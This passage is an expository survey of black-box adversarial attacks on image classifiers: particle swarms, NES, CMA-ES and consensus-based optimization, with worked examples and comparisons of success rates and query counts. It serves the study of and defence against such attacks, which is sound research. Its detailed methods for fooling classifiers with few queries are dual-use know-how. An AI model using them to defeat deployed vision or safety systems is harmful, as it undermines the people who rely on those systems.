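A particle swarm keeps the same candidates from start to finish and moves them through the search space, whereas a genetic algorithm replaces its weak candidates with the offspring of stronger ones. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced the particle swarm method in 1995 as a simulation of a flock of birds looking for food. In *They Might Not Be Giants*, Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019) turned it into AdversarialPSO, an attack on image classifiers that they say needs fewer queries than GenAttack.

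### Position and velocity

Each particle i has a position δᵢ, which is a perturbation with one number for each pixel value, and a velocity vᵢ, a list of the same length that gives its next move. The algorithm also stores bᵢ, the best position this particle has visited so far, and g, the best position any particle has visited. At each iteration it updates every particle with two equations:

vᵢ(t+1) = w·vᵢ(t) + c₁r₁·(g − δᵢ(t)) + c₂r₂·(bᵢ − δᵢ(t))

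δᵢ(t+1) = δᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t+1)

The first term, inertia, carries over a fraction w of the previous velocity. The second term pulls the particle towards the swarm's best point, and the third pulls it towards its own best point. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of these pulls, while r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, redrawn for each move so that the balance between the pulls varies. The attacker then clips the new position to the bound, queries the model once with it, and updates bᵢ and g if the result improves on them.

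In an example with two pixels and ε = 0.1, the fitness of a perturbation is 4δ₁ − 2δ₂, a formula the attacker does not know. The settings are w = 0.5 and c₁ = c₂ = 2, and the random draws are r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.3. The pull towards the swarm's best is then 0.8 times the distance to it, and the pull towards the particle's own best is 0.6 times the distance to that.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Fitness |
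|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 0.020 | −0.040 | 0.16 |
| Particle's own best | 0.000 | −0.090 | 0.18 |
| Swarm's best | 0.070 | −0.020 | 0.32 |
| Previous velocity | 0.020 | −0.020 | |
| Inertia | 0.010 | −0.010 | |
| Pull towards swarm's best | 0.040 | 0.016 | |
| Pull towards own best | −0.012 | −0.030 | |
| New velocity | 0.038 | −0.024 | |
| New position | 0.058 | −0.064 | 0.36 |

The pulls toward the particle's own best position and the swarm's best position act in opposite directions on both pixels. The pull toward the swarm's best is stronger on the first pixel, while on the second, inertia and the pull toward the particle's own best together outweigh it. The new position is better than both previous bests, so it becomes both bᵢ and g.

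Many versions lower w steadily during the run, so that particles make long moves early and short ones later.

### Moving instead of breeding

A genetic algorithm could use the two best points in the example as parents, taking each value from either parent with equal probability. A quarter of the children would then be (0.07, −0.09), with a fitness of 0.46, which is better than the particle's new position. Another quarter would be (0, −0.02), with a fitness of only 0.04, and the rest would copy a parent. Crossover copies values unchanged, while a particle moves part of the way towards a good value, or past it if the random draw is large.

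When a genetic algorithm drops a candidate, it loses the information that candidate held, so GenAttack copies its elite into each new generation. A particle that makes a bad move stays in the swarm, and its own best position still pulls it back. Because the swarm doesn't breed or discard candidates, it has no selection probabilities or temperature to set.

A particle swarm uses fitness only to compare positions. In a targeted attack without a size penalty, it would therefore make the same moves whether the fitness was the target's probability or its log-odds. In GenAttack, however, that choice affects selection.

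Both pulls in the velocity equation are differences between positions the swarm has already visited, which limits the search. If no particle has changed a pixel value, both pulls on that value are zero, and without an initial velocity it never changes. The pulls also fade as the particles gather around one point, so a swarm that gathers too early stops exploring.

### AdversarialPSO

Mosli and colleagues score each candidate by how far it lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, minus a penalty for the size of the perturbation:

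fitness = |p₀ − p₁| − (c/n)·‖δ‖₂,

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the correct label before and after the change. In a targeted attack, the fitness is instead the rise in the target's probability. Read literally, the absolute value would also reward a perturbation that made the classifier more confident in the correct label. The accompanying text describes a drop, so the bars are probably a slip.

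The penalty is small, but it can matter at the start. If n is the number of pixel values, a typical successful perturbation on CIFAR-10, with an L2 of 1.41, has its fitness reduced by about 0.0005 at their setting of c = 1. The algorithm initially sets the swarm's best position to the original image, with a fitness of zero, and a particle can replace it only if it lowers the classifier's confidence by more than its penalty. When the classifier is 99.99% confident, the first small changes may lower its confidence by less than the penalty, in which case the swarm's best position pulls every particle back towards the original. ZOO avoided this sort of problem by using logarithms.

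Each particle starts as the original image with a random subset of its values changed, 5% on CIFAR-10 (about 154 of 3,072) and 30% on MNIST. Even if the subsets for the ten particles on CIFAR-10 are independent, about 60% of the values start unchanged in all of them, and the velocity equation alone cannot change these values. Mosli and colleagues therefore borrow mutation from genetic algorithms, occasionally changing a random subset of a particle's values in random directions.

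They also use only the sign of the velocity, so each value moves up or down by the step size times a random number between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, the signs are plus and minus, so with a step size of 0.05 and a random number of 0.5, the particle moves to (0.045, −0.065). Its fitness there is 0.31, just below the swarm's best. The distances to the two best points now matter only when they change the sign of the velocity. These particles keep taking steps of the same typical size near a good point, where ordinary particles would slow down, so they easily overshoot it.

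Two inexpensive additions look for smaller perturbations, each at a cost of one query per iteration:

- The baseline particle is a randomly chosen particle that returns to the original image at the start of each iteration and takes one step towards the swarm's best. If an adversarial example lies within that one step, the attack finds it with little excess noise.
- The centroid is the average of all the particles' positions. Averaging cancels the changes on which the particles disagree and keeps those they share, so the centroid tends to lie closer to the original image than the particles do.

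When the best fitness has not improved for five iterations, the attack doubles both the step size and the perturbation bound. GenAttack, by contrast, makes its mutations smaller when it stalls and leaves the bound unchanged. Mosli and colleagues accept that larger steps add needless noise, which their attack removes afterwards in a reduction stage. It goes through the changed values, halves each one's difference from the original and checks the label after each change. When the label reverts, it undoes the last change and stops. They later found that first restoring values completely wherever this did not revert the label, then halving the remaining differences, cut the average number of queries by almost a third.

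The attack used ten particles on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and twenty on ImageNet, where the target model was Inception-v3. The untargeted tests covered 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 150 from ImageNet. The targeted tests used 111 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried all nine wrong labels on each image.

| Dataset | Untargeted success | Average queries | Average L2 | Targeted success | Average queries |
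|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 593 | 4.14 | 72.6% | 1,882 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 1,224 | 1.41 | 72.0% | 6,512 |
| ImageNet | 82.0% | 2,833 | 3.83 | – | – |

The untargeted attack also worked on other kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 97.8% of images against a capsule network, which groups its neurons into small units, and on every image against a ResNet.

The query counts are far below ZOO's, but the perturbations are larger, with an average L2 on CIFAR-10 seven times that of ZOO. For ImageNet, Mosli and colleagues claim to use about 450 times fewer queries than ZOO, based on 1,280,000 queries for ZOO. ZOO's own untargeted test stopped at 384,000 queries, which would make the reduction at most 136 times.

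### How many particles?

Mosli and colleagues tested different swarm sizes and bounds on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They turned off the doubling rule and the reduction stage, so the bound stayed fixed during each run. Each particle started with 10% of its values changed.

| Particles | Bound ε | Success rate | Average L2 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% | 2.57 | 215 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 90% | 2.42 | 912 |
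| 100 | 0.15 | 96% | 2.40 | 1,618 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.72 | 2,184 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 83% | 1.30 | 2,764 |

A larger swarm fails less often but needs nearly as many iterations. Dividing the queries by the number of particles gives about 22 iterations for the swarm of ten and 16 for the swarm of a hundred, so the number of queries grows almost as fast as the swarm.

Running a small swarm several times might take fewer queries than running a large one once. If each run of ten particles had an independent 63% chance of success, three runs would succeed on 95% of images with about 645 queries at most. The real success rate would be lower, because some images are harder to attack and all three runs would fail on them. Mosli and colleagues did not try this, though they suggest splitting one swarm into several smaller ones with different starting points or settings.

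Changing more values at the start made the attack worse. With ten particles and the same bound of 0.15, success fell from 63% to 43% and the average L2 more than doubled when the attack started by changing all the values instead of a tenth of them. Mosli and colleagues suggest that the distance penalty held these particles back. Random changes cancelling each other out may also have contributed.

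### SWISS: a region for each particle

Mosli and colleagues' second attack, Swarms with Individual Search Spaces (SWISS), searches for the parts of an image that the classifier depends on. It treats the image as a row of d values and divides it into consecutive chunks, one for each of the P particles. The chunks have random lengths of up to 2d/P values, and the last particle gets whatever remains.

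Each particle changes its entire chunk and queries the classifier. In the best-performing setting, it changes the values by as much as the pixel range allows. The attack keeps the chunks that produced a wrong label, restores the rest of the image, and divides their values among the particles again. It repeats this until it can't narrow the region any further. With two particles, the procedure is much like a binary search. The attack can fail when the label depends on values in different chunks, because no particle then changes enough of them. If a larger swarm stalls, SWISS reduces the number of particles by 10% and gives each a bigger chunk.

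In untargeted attacks with three particles, SWISS succeeded on 100% of MNIST images, 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 70.7% of ImageNet images, using an average of 3,043, 2,457 and 8,429 queries respectively. Its perturbations were smaller than AdversarialPSO's only on MNIST. Narrowing the region takes only three queries per round, so most of the queries probably went to the final step, which removes excess changes by testing values one at a time.

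Targeted attacks succeeded in only 19.4% of attempts on MNIST and 31.9% on CIFAR-10, where they took an average of 45,308 queries. Pushing a large block of pixels to extreme values can easily destroy the evidence for the correct label but is a poor way to create evidence for a particular wrong one.

SWISS reuses more of AdversarialPSO's code than of its search method. The particles in SWISS have fixed regions and don't move towards one another's best points, so its results are weak evidence about particle swarms.

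### Does AdversarialPSO beat GenAttack?

Mosli and colleagues ran GenAttack's released code and concluded that AdversarialPSO did better on query count, image quality or both. The comparison uses AdversarialPSO's untargeted results, but the GenAttack figures are presumably for the harder, targeted task. Alzantot and colleagues designed GenAttack for targeted attacks, and Mosli and colleagues say the only parameter they changed was its ImageNet step limit. The table below adds AdversarialPSO's targeted results. All the query counts are averages.

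| Dataset | AdversarialPSO, untargeted | AdversarialPSO, targeted | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3%, 593 queries | 72.6%, 1,882 queries | 94.5%, 1,801 queries |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6%, 1,224 queries | 72.0%, 6,512 queries | 98.1%, 1,360 queries |
| ImageNet | 82.0%, 2,833 queries | – | 74.7%, 8,590 queries |

If GenAttack's runs were targeted, it was clearly the better attack on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded far more often with about a fifth of the queries. On MNIST the query counts were similar, but GenAttack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher.

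The perturbation bounds also favour AdversarialPSO. On MNIST, GenAttack's bound is fixed at 0.3, while AdversarialPSO's starts at 0.5. Bhagoji, He and colleagues point out in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* that a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey. After one doubling, AdversarialPSO's bound is 1.0, which is no constraint. On CIFAR-10, both attacks start at 0.05, but AdversarialPSO's bound reaches 0.2 after two doublings.

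The swarm-size table gives some idea of how AdversarialPSO performs with a fixed bound. With 100 particles and a bound of 0.075, which is 50% larger than GenAttack's, it succeeded on 83% of images. The test was presumably untargeted, which is easier, yet GenAttack reached 96.5% on targeted attacks under its tighter bound. GenAttack's budget of 100,000 queries helped, but its median successful attack used only 804.

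On ImageNet, Mosli and colleagues stopped GenAttack after 30,000 queries, a reasonable limit for a realistic attacker. GenAttack's 100% success rate in the original tests came with a much larger budget. Mosli and colleagues also call the original median of 11,081 queries an average, but the two can differ a lot because a few difficult images can raise an average without affecting the median. On MNIST, GenAttack averaged 1,801 queries in their own runs, while Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 996.

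AdversarialPSO changed considerably before its publication in 2020. The published version assigns each particle blocks of pixels to change and makes the blocks smaller as the search proceeds. If a change lowers the fitness, the particle tries the opposite direction. Success rates were 98.5% on MNIST, 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96.9% on ImageNet. The published paper describes the number of queries as comparable to that of previous attacks, whereas the earlier version claimed substantially fewer.

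### A swarm under a fixed bound

Bhagoji and colleagues had already compared a standard particle swarm with gradient estimation, using the same target and a fixed bound for both. They ran the swarm with 100 particles, using a public software package. Their gradient estimation attack splits the pixel values into random groups of eight. It raises and lowers all the values in a group together, which takes two queries, and assigns the average slope to all eight. Estimating one gradient for an MNIST image this way takes 196 queries instead of 1,568, and the attack repeats this for up to 40 steps.

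All the attacks in the table below are untargeted. The bound is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST: success, queries | CIFAR-10: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 84.1%, 10,000 | 89.2%, 7,700 |
| Gradient estimate in groups, many steps | 98.4%, 8,000 | 99.0%, 7,680 |
| Full gradient estimate, one step | 92.9%, 1,568 | 86.0%, 6,144 |

With similar numbers of queries, repeated gradient estimation succeeded more often than the swarm on both datasets, and its perturbations were about a third as large in L2. The swarm also took 21 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 0.43 seconds for gradient estimation. Even the one-step attack outperformed the swarm on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the swarm had a slightly higher success rate and a smaller average perturbation than the one-step attack, although Bhagoji and colleagues write that the one-step attack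 outperformed it.

They tried a large range of parameters, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the result. The velocity equation probably explains it. If r₁ and r₂ are single numbers, as in the equation above, every new position before clipping is a combination of the swarm's starting positions and velocities. A hundred particles that start at rest can then explore at most 100 independent directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space. Implementations can avoid this limit by drawing separate random numbers for each pixel value, and AdversarialPSO avoids it by taking signs. But the swarm still uses each query only to decide whether one position is better than another, while gradient estimation also uses the size of the difference.

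Mosli and colleagues argue that a swarm is less likely than a gradient method to get trapped at a local optimum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses local search to show that there are many local optima in the problem of finding the least noisy perturbation that changes the label. But an attacker who only needs some adversarial example within a bound doesn't have to find the best one. Local optima didn't stop the attack by Bhagoji and colleagues that repeated the full gradient estimate over many steps, which succeeded on every image in both datasets.

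### Fewer dimensions

Swarm attacks from 2026 often search a short description of a perturbation instead of its pixels. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) attacks models that combine visible and infrared images with text. Each of its 20 particles is a logo design described by 20 numbers: three for geometry, nine for the shape of the pattern, two for mixing and six for colour. The search runs for at most 200 iterations, so it tests up to about 4,000 designs, each on a visible and an infrared image. The swarm has one particle per dimension, whereas AdversarialPSO on ImageNet had one for every 13,410 dimensions.

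*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) uses a swarm to design patches that hide pedestrians from infrared detectors. A particle's position records how far to bend the edges of each block in the patch and which blocks to include. Including a block is a yes-or-no choice, so there is no gradient to estimate, but the swarm needs only the detector's confidence scores. The paper recommends particle swarms specifically for compact search spaces.

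An attacker can also learn a compact search space from data. In *Optimizing Latent Variables in Integrating Transfer and Query Based Attack Framework*, the attacker trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a full-size adversarial perturbation. The swarm then searches over those numbers rather than over the pixels directly.

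## Evolution strategies and what a population adds

Genetic algorithms and particle swarms keep a set of candidate perturbations and improve its members. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes an evolution strategy as optimizing a probability distribution over candidates instead of the candidates themselves. The attacker draws a batch of samples from the distribution, queries the classifier on each, moves the distribution towards the samples that scored well, and discards the samples. In the simplest version, the distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, and only its centre moves.

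The gradient-estimation attack by Ilyas and colleagues uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a method of this kind from the evolutionary computation literature. It needed about as many queries as GenAttack on ImageNet. Since NES is both an evolution strategy and a gradient estimator, the difference between evolutionary search and gradient estimation may be smaller than it sounds.

### How NES estimates a gradient

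Let δ be the centre of the cloud, σ its width and u a list of n independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A sample is then δ + σu. NES tries to raise the average fitness of the cloud,

J(δ) = E[Φ(δ + σu)],

where E is the average over u. The attacker can't differentiate the fitness Φ without the classifier's weights. But moving the centre changes only how likely each sample is, and the attacker chose that probability. If π(z) is the probability density of drawing the perturbation z, then

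∇J = ∫ Φ(z) ∇π(z) dz = ∫ Φ(z) π(z) ∇log π(z) dz = E[Φ(δ + σu) · u] / σ,

because ∇log π(z) is u/σ for Gaussian noise. The derivative now falls on the density, which has a simple formula, and the classifier enters only through its scores. To estimate ∇J, the attacker multiplies each sample's direction u by its fitness and takes the average.

When σ is small, this is also an estimate of the classifier's own gradient g. Near the centre, Φ(δ + σu) is approximately Φ(δ) + σ(g·u), and the estimate multiplies this by u before averaging. The Φ(δ)u term averages to zero because u and −u are equally likely. The σ(g·u)u term averages to σg because the entries of u are independent and have variance 1, and dividing by σ leaves g.

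With few samples, the constant does not cancel by itself, and it can be far larger than the part that carries information. Ilyas and colleagues therefore use mirrored pairs, querying δ − σu for every δ + σu. With k pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2kσ) · Σ [Φ(δ + σuᵢ) − Φ(δ − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

The four-pixel classifier from the GenAttack example has Φ = −0.6 + w·δ with w = (4, −2, 1, −3). Suppose the attacker starts from the original image with σ = 0.001 and tries the direction u = (1, −1, 1, 1), with entries of ±1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The queries at +σu and −σu return −0.596 and −0.604. Their difference is 0.008, and dividing by 2σ gives 4, so the estimate is 4u = (4, −4, 4, 4). The true gradient is w, so the estimate has the right sign for three of the four pixels. Without the mirrored query, the estimate would have been −596u, which points the wrong way.

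The attack uses only the signs of this estimate. A step of 0.05 with these signs raises the fitness by 0.20, while the correct signs would have raised it by 0.50. Three more pairs of queries, in directions at right angles to the first and to each other, would recover w exactly. That makes eight queries for four pixels, or two per pixel value, the same as ZOO's method.

On ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues use 50 queries per step, which test 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. If all the entries of the gradient were the same size, this estimate would get about 50.4% of their signs right, or roughly 2,000 more right than wrong. A step along the estimated signs would change a linear score about four times as much as a step along random signs, and nearly always in the helpful direction. A white-box step would change the score about 130 times as much as the estimated step. The median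 attack takes 11,550 queries, or 231 steps, and so succeeds after trying 5,775 directions, about 2% of the number of pixel values. Momentum carries part of each estimate over to the next step, which averages out some of the noise.

This attack uses its population of 50 samples to estimate a gradient. It discards the samples after each step and never selects among them or recombines them. Ilyas and colleagues describe their special case of NES as a finite-difference estimate in random directions and consider it closer to gradient-based techniques than to evolutionary algorithms.

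With a wide cloud, an evolution strategy instead raises the average score over a neighbourhood, so it favours points whose neighbours also score well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) tested this on a simulated walking humanoid. The evolution strategy's controllers tolerated random parameter changes much better than controllers of similar performance from a genetic algorithm or a standard gradient-based method. At σ = 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step on the 0 to 255 scale, the cloud is too narrow for this preference to matter much.

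### CMA-ES: learning the shape of the cloud

NES spreads its samples equally in all directions. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) also learns which directions are worth trying. It draws samples from a Gaussian distribution with centre m and covariance σ²C, where the matrix C records how widely each value varies and which values vary together. After ranking the samples, it moves m towards a weighted average of the best ones and updates the matrix:

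C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)·C + c₁·p pᵀ + c_μ·Σ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ is the displacement of the i-th best sample from the centre, divided by σ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The evolution path p is a running average of the centre's recent moves. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ set how quickly old information loses weight. Fitness affects the update only through the ranking, as in QuEry Attack's tournaments.

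Suppose an image has two pixels, C starts as the identity matrix, and the best sample lies at y = (1, −1). With c_μ = 0.5 and c₁ = 0, the new matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 off it. The next samples spread about 1.7 times as widely along the line where one pixel rises and the other falls as along the line where both rise together. The centre's move, rather than the matrix, records which pixel should rise.

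The evolution path captures whether successive moves keep going in the same direction, which a single generation can't show. According to *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012), the path has a large effect on speed and accuracy when each generation is small. Attackers usually work with small generations because their queries are limited.

CMA-ES also relies on gradients. *Natural Gradient Interpretation of Rank-One Update in CMA-ES* (2024) interprets the evolution-path term as a gradient step on the distribution's parameters. NES and CMA-ES differ mainly in which parameters they adjust.

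*Evolution Attack On Neural Networks* (2019) used CMA-ES to attack image classifiers. CMA-ES is difficult to use on images because its covariance matrix C is so large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so C has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and for a 299 by 299 colour image it would have 36 billion. Each generation also adds little information to C. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on the method, points out that the sum over the best μ samples has a rank of at most μ. With 25 selected samples, the sum therefore provides information about at most 25 directions. Attackers therefore search a coarse grid or use diagonal CMA-ES, which learns a separate width for each value but ignores how values vary together.

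### Consensus-based optimization

Consensus-based optimization (CBO), which dates from 2017, simplifies the particle swarm. Its particles have no velocity and no memory of their own best positions. At each step, the algorithm computes one weighted average of their positions, the consensus point:

c = Σ exp(αΦᵢ)·δᵢ / Σ exp(αΦᵢ).

Every particle then moves towards the consensus point c, with random noise added in proportion to its distance from c, so distant particles explore widely and the noise shrinks as the particles gather. The constant α sets how much more weight fitter particles get in computing c. At α = 0, c is the plain average of the particles' positions, and as α grows, c approaches the best particle.

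These weights equal GenAttack's selection probabilities when α is one over the temperature, so the consensus point of GenAttack's population is the average parent it would draw. For parents A and B in the four-pixel example, the default temperature gives weights of 32% and 68%, and the consensus point has a fitness of −0.34. That is worse than B's −0.27, because under a linear fitness an average can never beat the best point that went into it. Crossover of the same two parents can beat both, as the child that took one value from A and three from B did with a fitness of +0.17.

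If each particle jumps all the way to the consensus point before fixed-width noise is added, the swarm becomes a cloud around that point. Riedl, Klock and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient is All You Need?*, call this consensus hopping. It is an evolution strategy, with the consensus point as the only parent and the particles as its offspring.

### Is population search different in kind?

Alzantot and colleagues credit GenAttack's success against defences that obscure gradients to its "gradient-free nature". Mosli and colleagues expected a swarm to be less prone than a gradient method to getting trapped at a local optimum. Behind both claims is an argument that runs roughly as follows:

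1. A genetic algorithm or swarm never computes a gradient. It only compares candidates or weights them by fitness.
2. Its moves therefore don't follow the gradient.
3. Its population covers several regions at once, so it can leave a local optimum that would trap a gradient method.
4. Attackers meet such optima, or meet classifiers whose gradients are useless.
5. Population search can therefore succeed where gradient estimation fails.

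GenAttack's code computes no gradient, and NES doesn't differentiate the classifier either. Both attacks submit images and read scores, so a defence that only breaks backpropagation hinders neither of them. GenAttack therefore has an advantage here over white-box attacks, but not over NES.

The step from "computes no gradient" to "doesn't follow the gradient" is where the argument is weakest. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, prove that consensus hopping and NES approximate the same gradient. When the noise is narrow, exp(αΦ) is approximately a constant times 1 + ασ(g·u). The weighted average of the noise directions is then about ασg, and multiplying by the width σ gives the move

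ασ²·g.

The NES move is ησ²·g, where η is its learning rate. If the attacker chooses the constants so that both factors equal the same small number s, each method takes the gradient step s·g, with an error of order s^(3/2). For the linear four-pixel classifier, the error is zero for both methods.

A similar effect appears when an algorithm uses only the sign of a fitness difference and not its size, a case the theorem does not address. If an attacker queries the mirrored pair from the NES example and keeps the fitter one, the attacker moves in the direction (1, −1, 1, 1), as NES would have. Averaged over many random directions, the kept moves point along the gradient, because each one leads uphill. An algorithm built on mutation and selection therefore follows the gradient wherever the landscape is smooth at the scale of its mutations, even if it was not designed to.

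The theorem assumes a smooth fitness function, narrow noise and infinitely many samples. Roith and colleagues leave the case of finite samples open because a proof would need good bounds on how much the estimates vary. In an actual attack, this variation is so large that only 50.4% of the estimated signs are correct. GenAttack's mutations also start at up to 0.02 on ImageNet, twenty times the width of the noise in NES, so they can cross small steps or kinks in the fitness that would distort a very local estimate.

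Riedl and colleagues had already proved that, for finite swarms, the consensus point of ordinary CBO follows gradient descent plus a random disturbance, part of which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of particles. But their bound on the disturbance also contains a term of the same order as the gradient step, so the theorem doesn't rule out errors as large as the step. They think a better proof could remove this term.

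Neither theorem covers crossover, because GenAttack's children don't come from a symmetrical distribution around one centre. A child inherits the values its parents share and takes one parent's value wherever they differ, so the population determines which values vary. Selection still favours children that lie uphill. Crossover changes which directions the search tries, much as the covariance matrix does in CMA-ES, but this alone does not make the search independent of the gradient.

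*Kinetic description and convergence analysis of genetic algorithms for global optimization* (2023) partly connects the two families by recovering CBO from a genetic algorithm with scaled parameters. *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Evolution Strategies* (Fornasier, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this algorithm that picks one parent uniformly at random and the other with the exponential weights that GenAttack uses for both. The derivation of CBO is formal and assumes a large population, so it is of little use for understanding a population of six images that swap pixel values.

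### Can the same algorithm be local and global?

Fornasier and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of functions with many local minima, consensus hopping converges exponentially fast to a point near the global minimum, wherever it starts, provided α is large enough. This seems to contradict the gradient result. *Quantitative Mean-Field Limits for Recent Variants of Consensus-Based Optimization* (2026) adds a matching result on convergence in probability.

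The two theorems concern different settings of the same algorithm. Roith and colleagues need the step factor ασ² to be small. Fornasier and colleagues keep the width σ fixed and let α grow, so the factor grows without bound. Infinitely many Gaussian samples reach every part of the space, including the neighbourhood of the global minimum, and a large α gives the best samples nearly all the weight, so the centre can jump there without following a slope.

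A real attacker has perhaps 50 samples, and with a very large α the consensus point is the best of them. Fornasier and colleagues warn that the constants in their error bounds can grow exponentially with the dimension. They also cite a general worst-case result that locating the minimum of a black-box function to accuracy r can take on the order of (L/r)ᵈ evaluations, where L limits how fast the function changes and d is the number of inputs. Many practical problems are far easier than this, as they note. But a few hundred queries can't cover a space of 3,072 pixel values, so an attack that succeeds with that many must do so for another reason.

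A spread-out swarm does have an advantage in two dimensions. On the Rastrigin function, a standard test with a regular grid of local minima, Roith and colleagues found that CBO reached the global minimum, while NES and consensus hopping settled in a local one. Actual attacks are needed to test whether this advantage carries over to images.

### CBO against NES on images

Roith and colleagues ran NES, consensus hopping and CBO under an L∞ bound of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the attacks changed pixel values directly, with a budget of 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, they searched a coarse grid, as GenAttack does, with budgets of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets. Its ImageNet results are for attacks on Inception-v3.

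| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,823 (0%) | 1,388 (1.6%) | 10,164 (1.7%) |
| Consensus hopping | 1,833 (0%) | 1,390 (1.6%) | 9,978 (2.1%) |
| CBO | 494 (0%) | 417 (1.5%) | 14,478 (3.5%) |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 840 (0%) | 533 (2.8%) | 6,768 (6.0%) |
| Full CMA-ES | – | 630 (0.8%) | 6,662 (0%) |

NES and consensus hopping differ by less than 2% in every column. Roith and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, but their settings make the two methods almost equivalent. Both use the same code apart from the gradient estimate, and the code rescales every estimate to the same length. With α = 10 and σ = 0.001, the exponential weights are nearly linear in the fitness. In the four-pixel example, the consensus step and its linear approximation differ by less than 0.1%. The tests therefore confirm the theorem only in a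 setting where it was very likely to hold, and they don't show how consensus hopping would behave with wider noise.

CBO's advantage on CIFAR-10 is large, but some of it may come from batch size. CBO evaluates ten particles per step, so its median of 310 queries amounts to about 31 steps. NES had a median of 1,786 queries at 51 per step, or about 35 steps. The two methods needed a similar number of steps, but each NES step used about five times as many queries. Roith and colleagues kept the NES batch size that Ilyas and colleagues had used for ImageNet. With smaller batches, NES might still not match CBO, because its estimates would be noisier.

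The starting point also matters in untargeted ImageNet attacks. NES starts from the clean image, whereas CBO starts from randomly perturbed copies of it. Against VGG-16, CBO needed a median of ten queries, which is a single batch. For at least half of the images, then, one of the initial copies was already adversarial, and the consensus point had no effect. The targeted result on CIFAR-10 is better evidence for CBO, since random noise rarely makes a classifier output a particular chosen label.

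The averages make CBO look worse on targeted ImageNet attacks than it was on a typical image.

| Target network | NES: average, median | CBO: average, median |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 10,164, 7,651 | 14,478, 7,800 |
| ResNet-50 | 5,931, 5,305 | 6,321, 3,730 |
| VGG-16 | 4,662, 4,234 | 3,591, 2,239 |

CBO had a lower median query count than NES on two of the three networks, and on VGG-16 its average was also lower. Roith and colleagues call its performance on targeted ImageNet attacks unsatisfactory, which fits Inception-v3 but is too harsh for VGG-16. Their histogram of query counts for Inception-v3 shows that CBO finished quickly more often than NES but took much longer on the hard images.

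They have no full explanation, but a two-dimensional example suggests one. The region with the target label was a small patch at the edge of the allowed box. A weighted average of points inside a box also lies inside it, so the consensus point keeps drawing the particles away from the edge. The best perturbation in the four-pixel example is also a corner of the box, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). If two particles have values of 0.1 and −0.1 for a pixel, their average is near zero, whereas crossover would copy one of the two values. This may give genetic algorithms an advantage in targeted attacks, but establishing that would require comparing GenAttack with and without crossover at an equal number of queries.

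Full CMA-ES did best on targeted Inception-v3 attacks, with no failures and a third fewer queries than NES. Roith and colleagues copied the ImageNet figures for CMA-ES from an earlier study by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, so differences in set-up may account for some of its advantage. The diagonal version used a similar number of queries on average but failed on 6% of images. If this difference between the two versions is typical, learning which values should change together helps most on the hard images.

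### Does an attacker need global search?

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, by Wojciech Zarzecki and Jarosław Arabas, is built on the claim that the attacker's problem has many local optima. To test this, they ran a local search with different random seeds. The search raises randomly chosen pixel values in small steps, keeping each change unless it lowers the objective, until the label changes. It then goes through the changed values one by one and reduces each as far as it can without restoring the original label. The runs ended at different perturbations of different quality, and they conclude from this that the claim is correct.

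The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the same search would end in different places even on a linear classifier. For the four-pixel image, w·δ must reach 0.6 to change the label. The search can get there by raising only the first value to 0.15, or by raising the first to 0.10 and the third to 0.20. In both cases, reducing any changed value restores the original label, so the search stops. Yet the smallest perturbation under the same rules is unique, at about (0.14, 0, 0.04, 0), and a search that adjusted both values together could reach it from either stopping point. Deep networks are not linear and probably do have many local optima, but the different end points of this search don't show that they do.

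Zarzecki and Arabas then ran seven global optimizers in untargeted attacks: a standard genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution (which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones), the grey wolf optimizer and a method called INFO. Each used a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 iterations. The objective rewards a low probability for the correct label and subtracts a penalty for perturbation size. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a bound of 0.1, without the penalty and with a small one. "First success" is averaged over successful runs.

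| Optimizer | No penalty: success, first success | Penalty of 0.1: success, first success |
|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 28.6%, 1.0 | 59.7%, 14.9 |
| JADE | 27.3%, 1.0 | 50.6%, 8.9 |
| SADE | 28.6%, 1.0 | 37.7%, 11.8 |
| SHADE | 26.0%, 1.0 | 40.3%, 6.3 |
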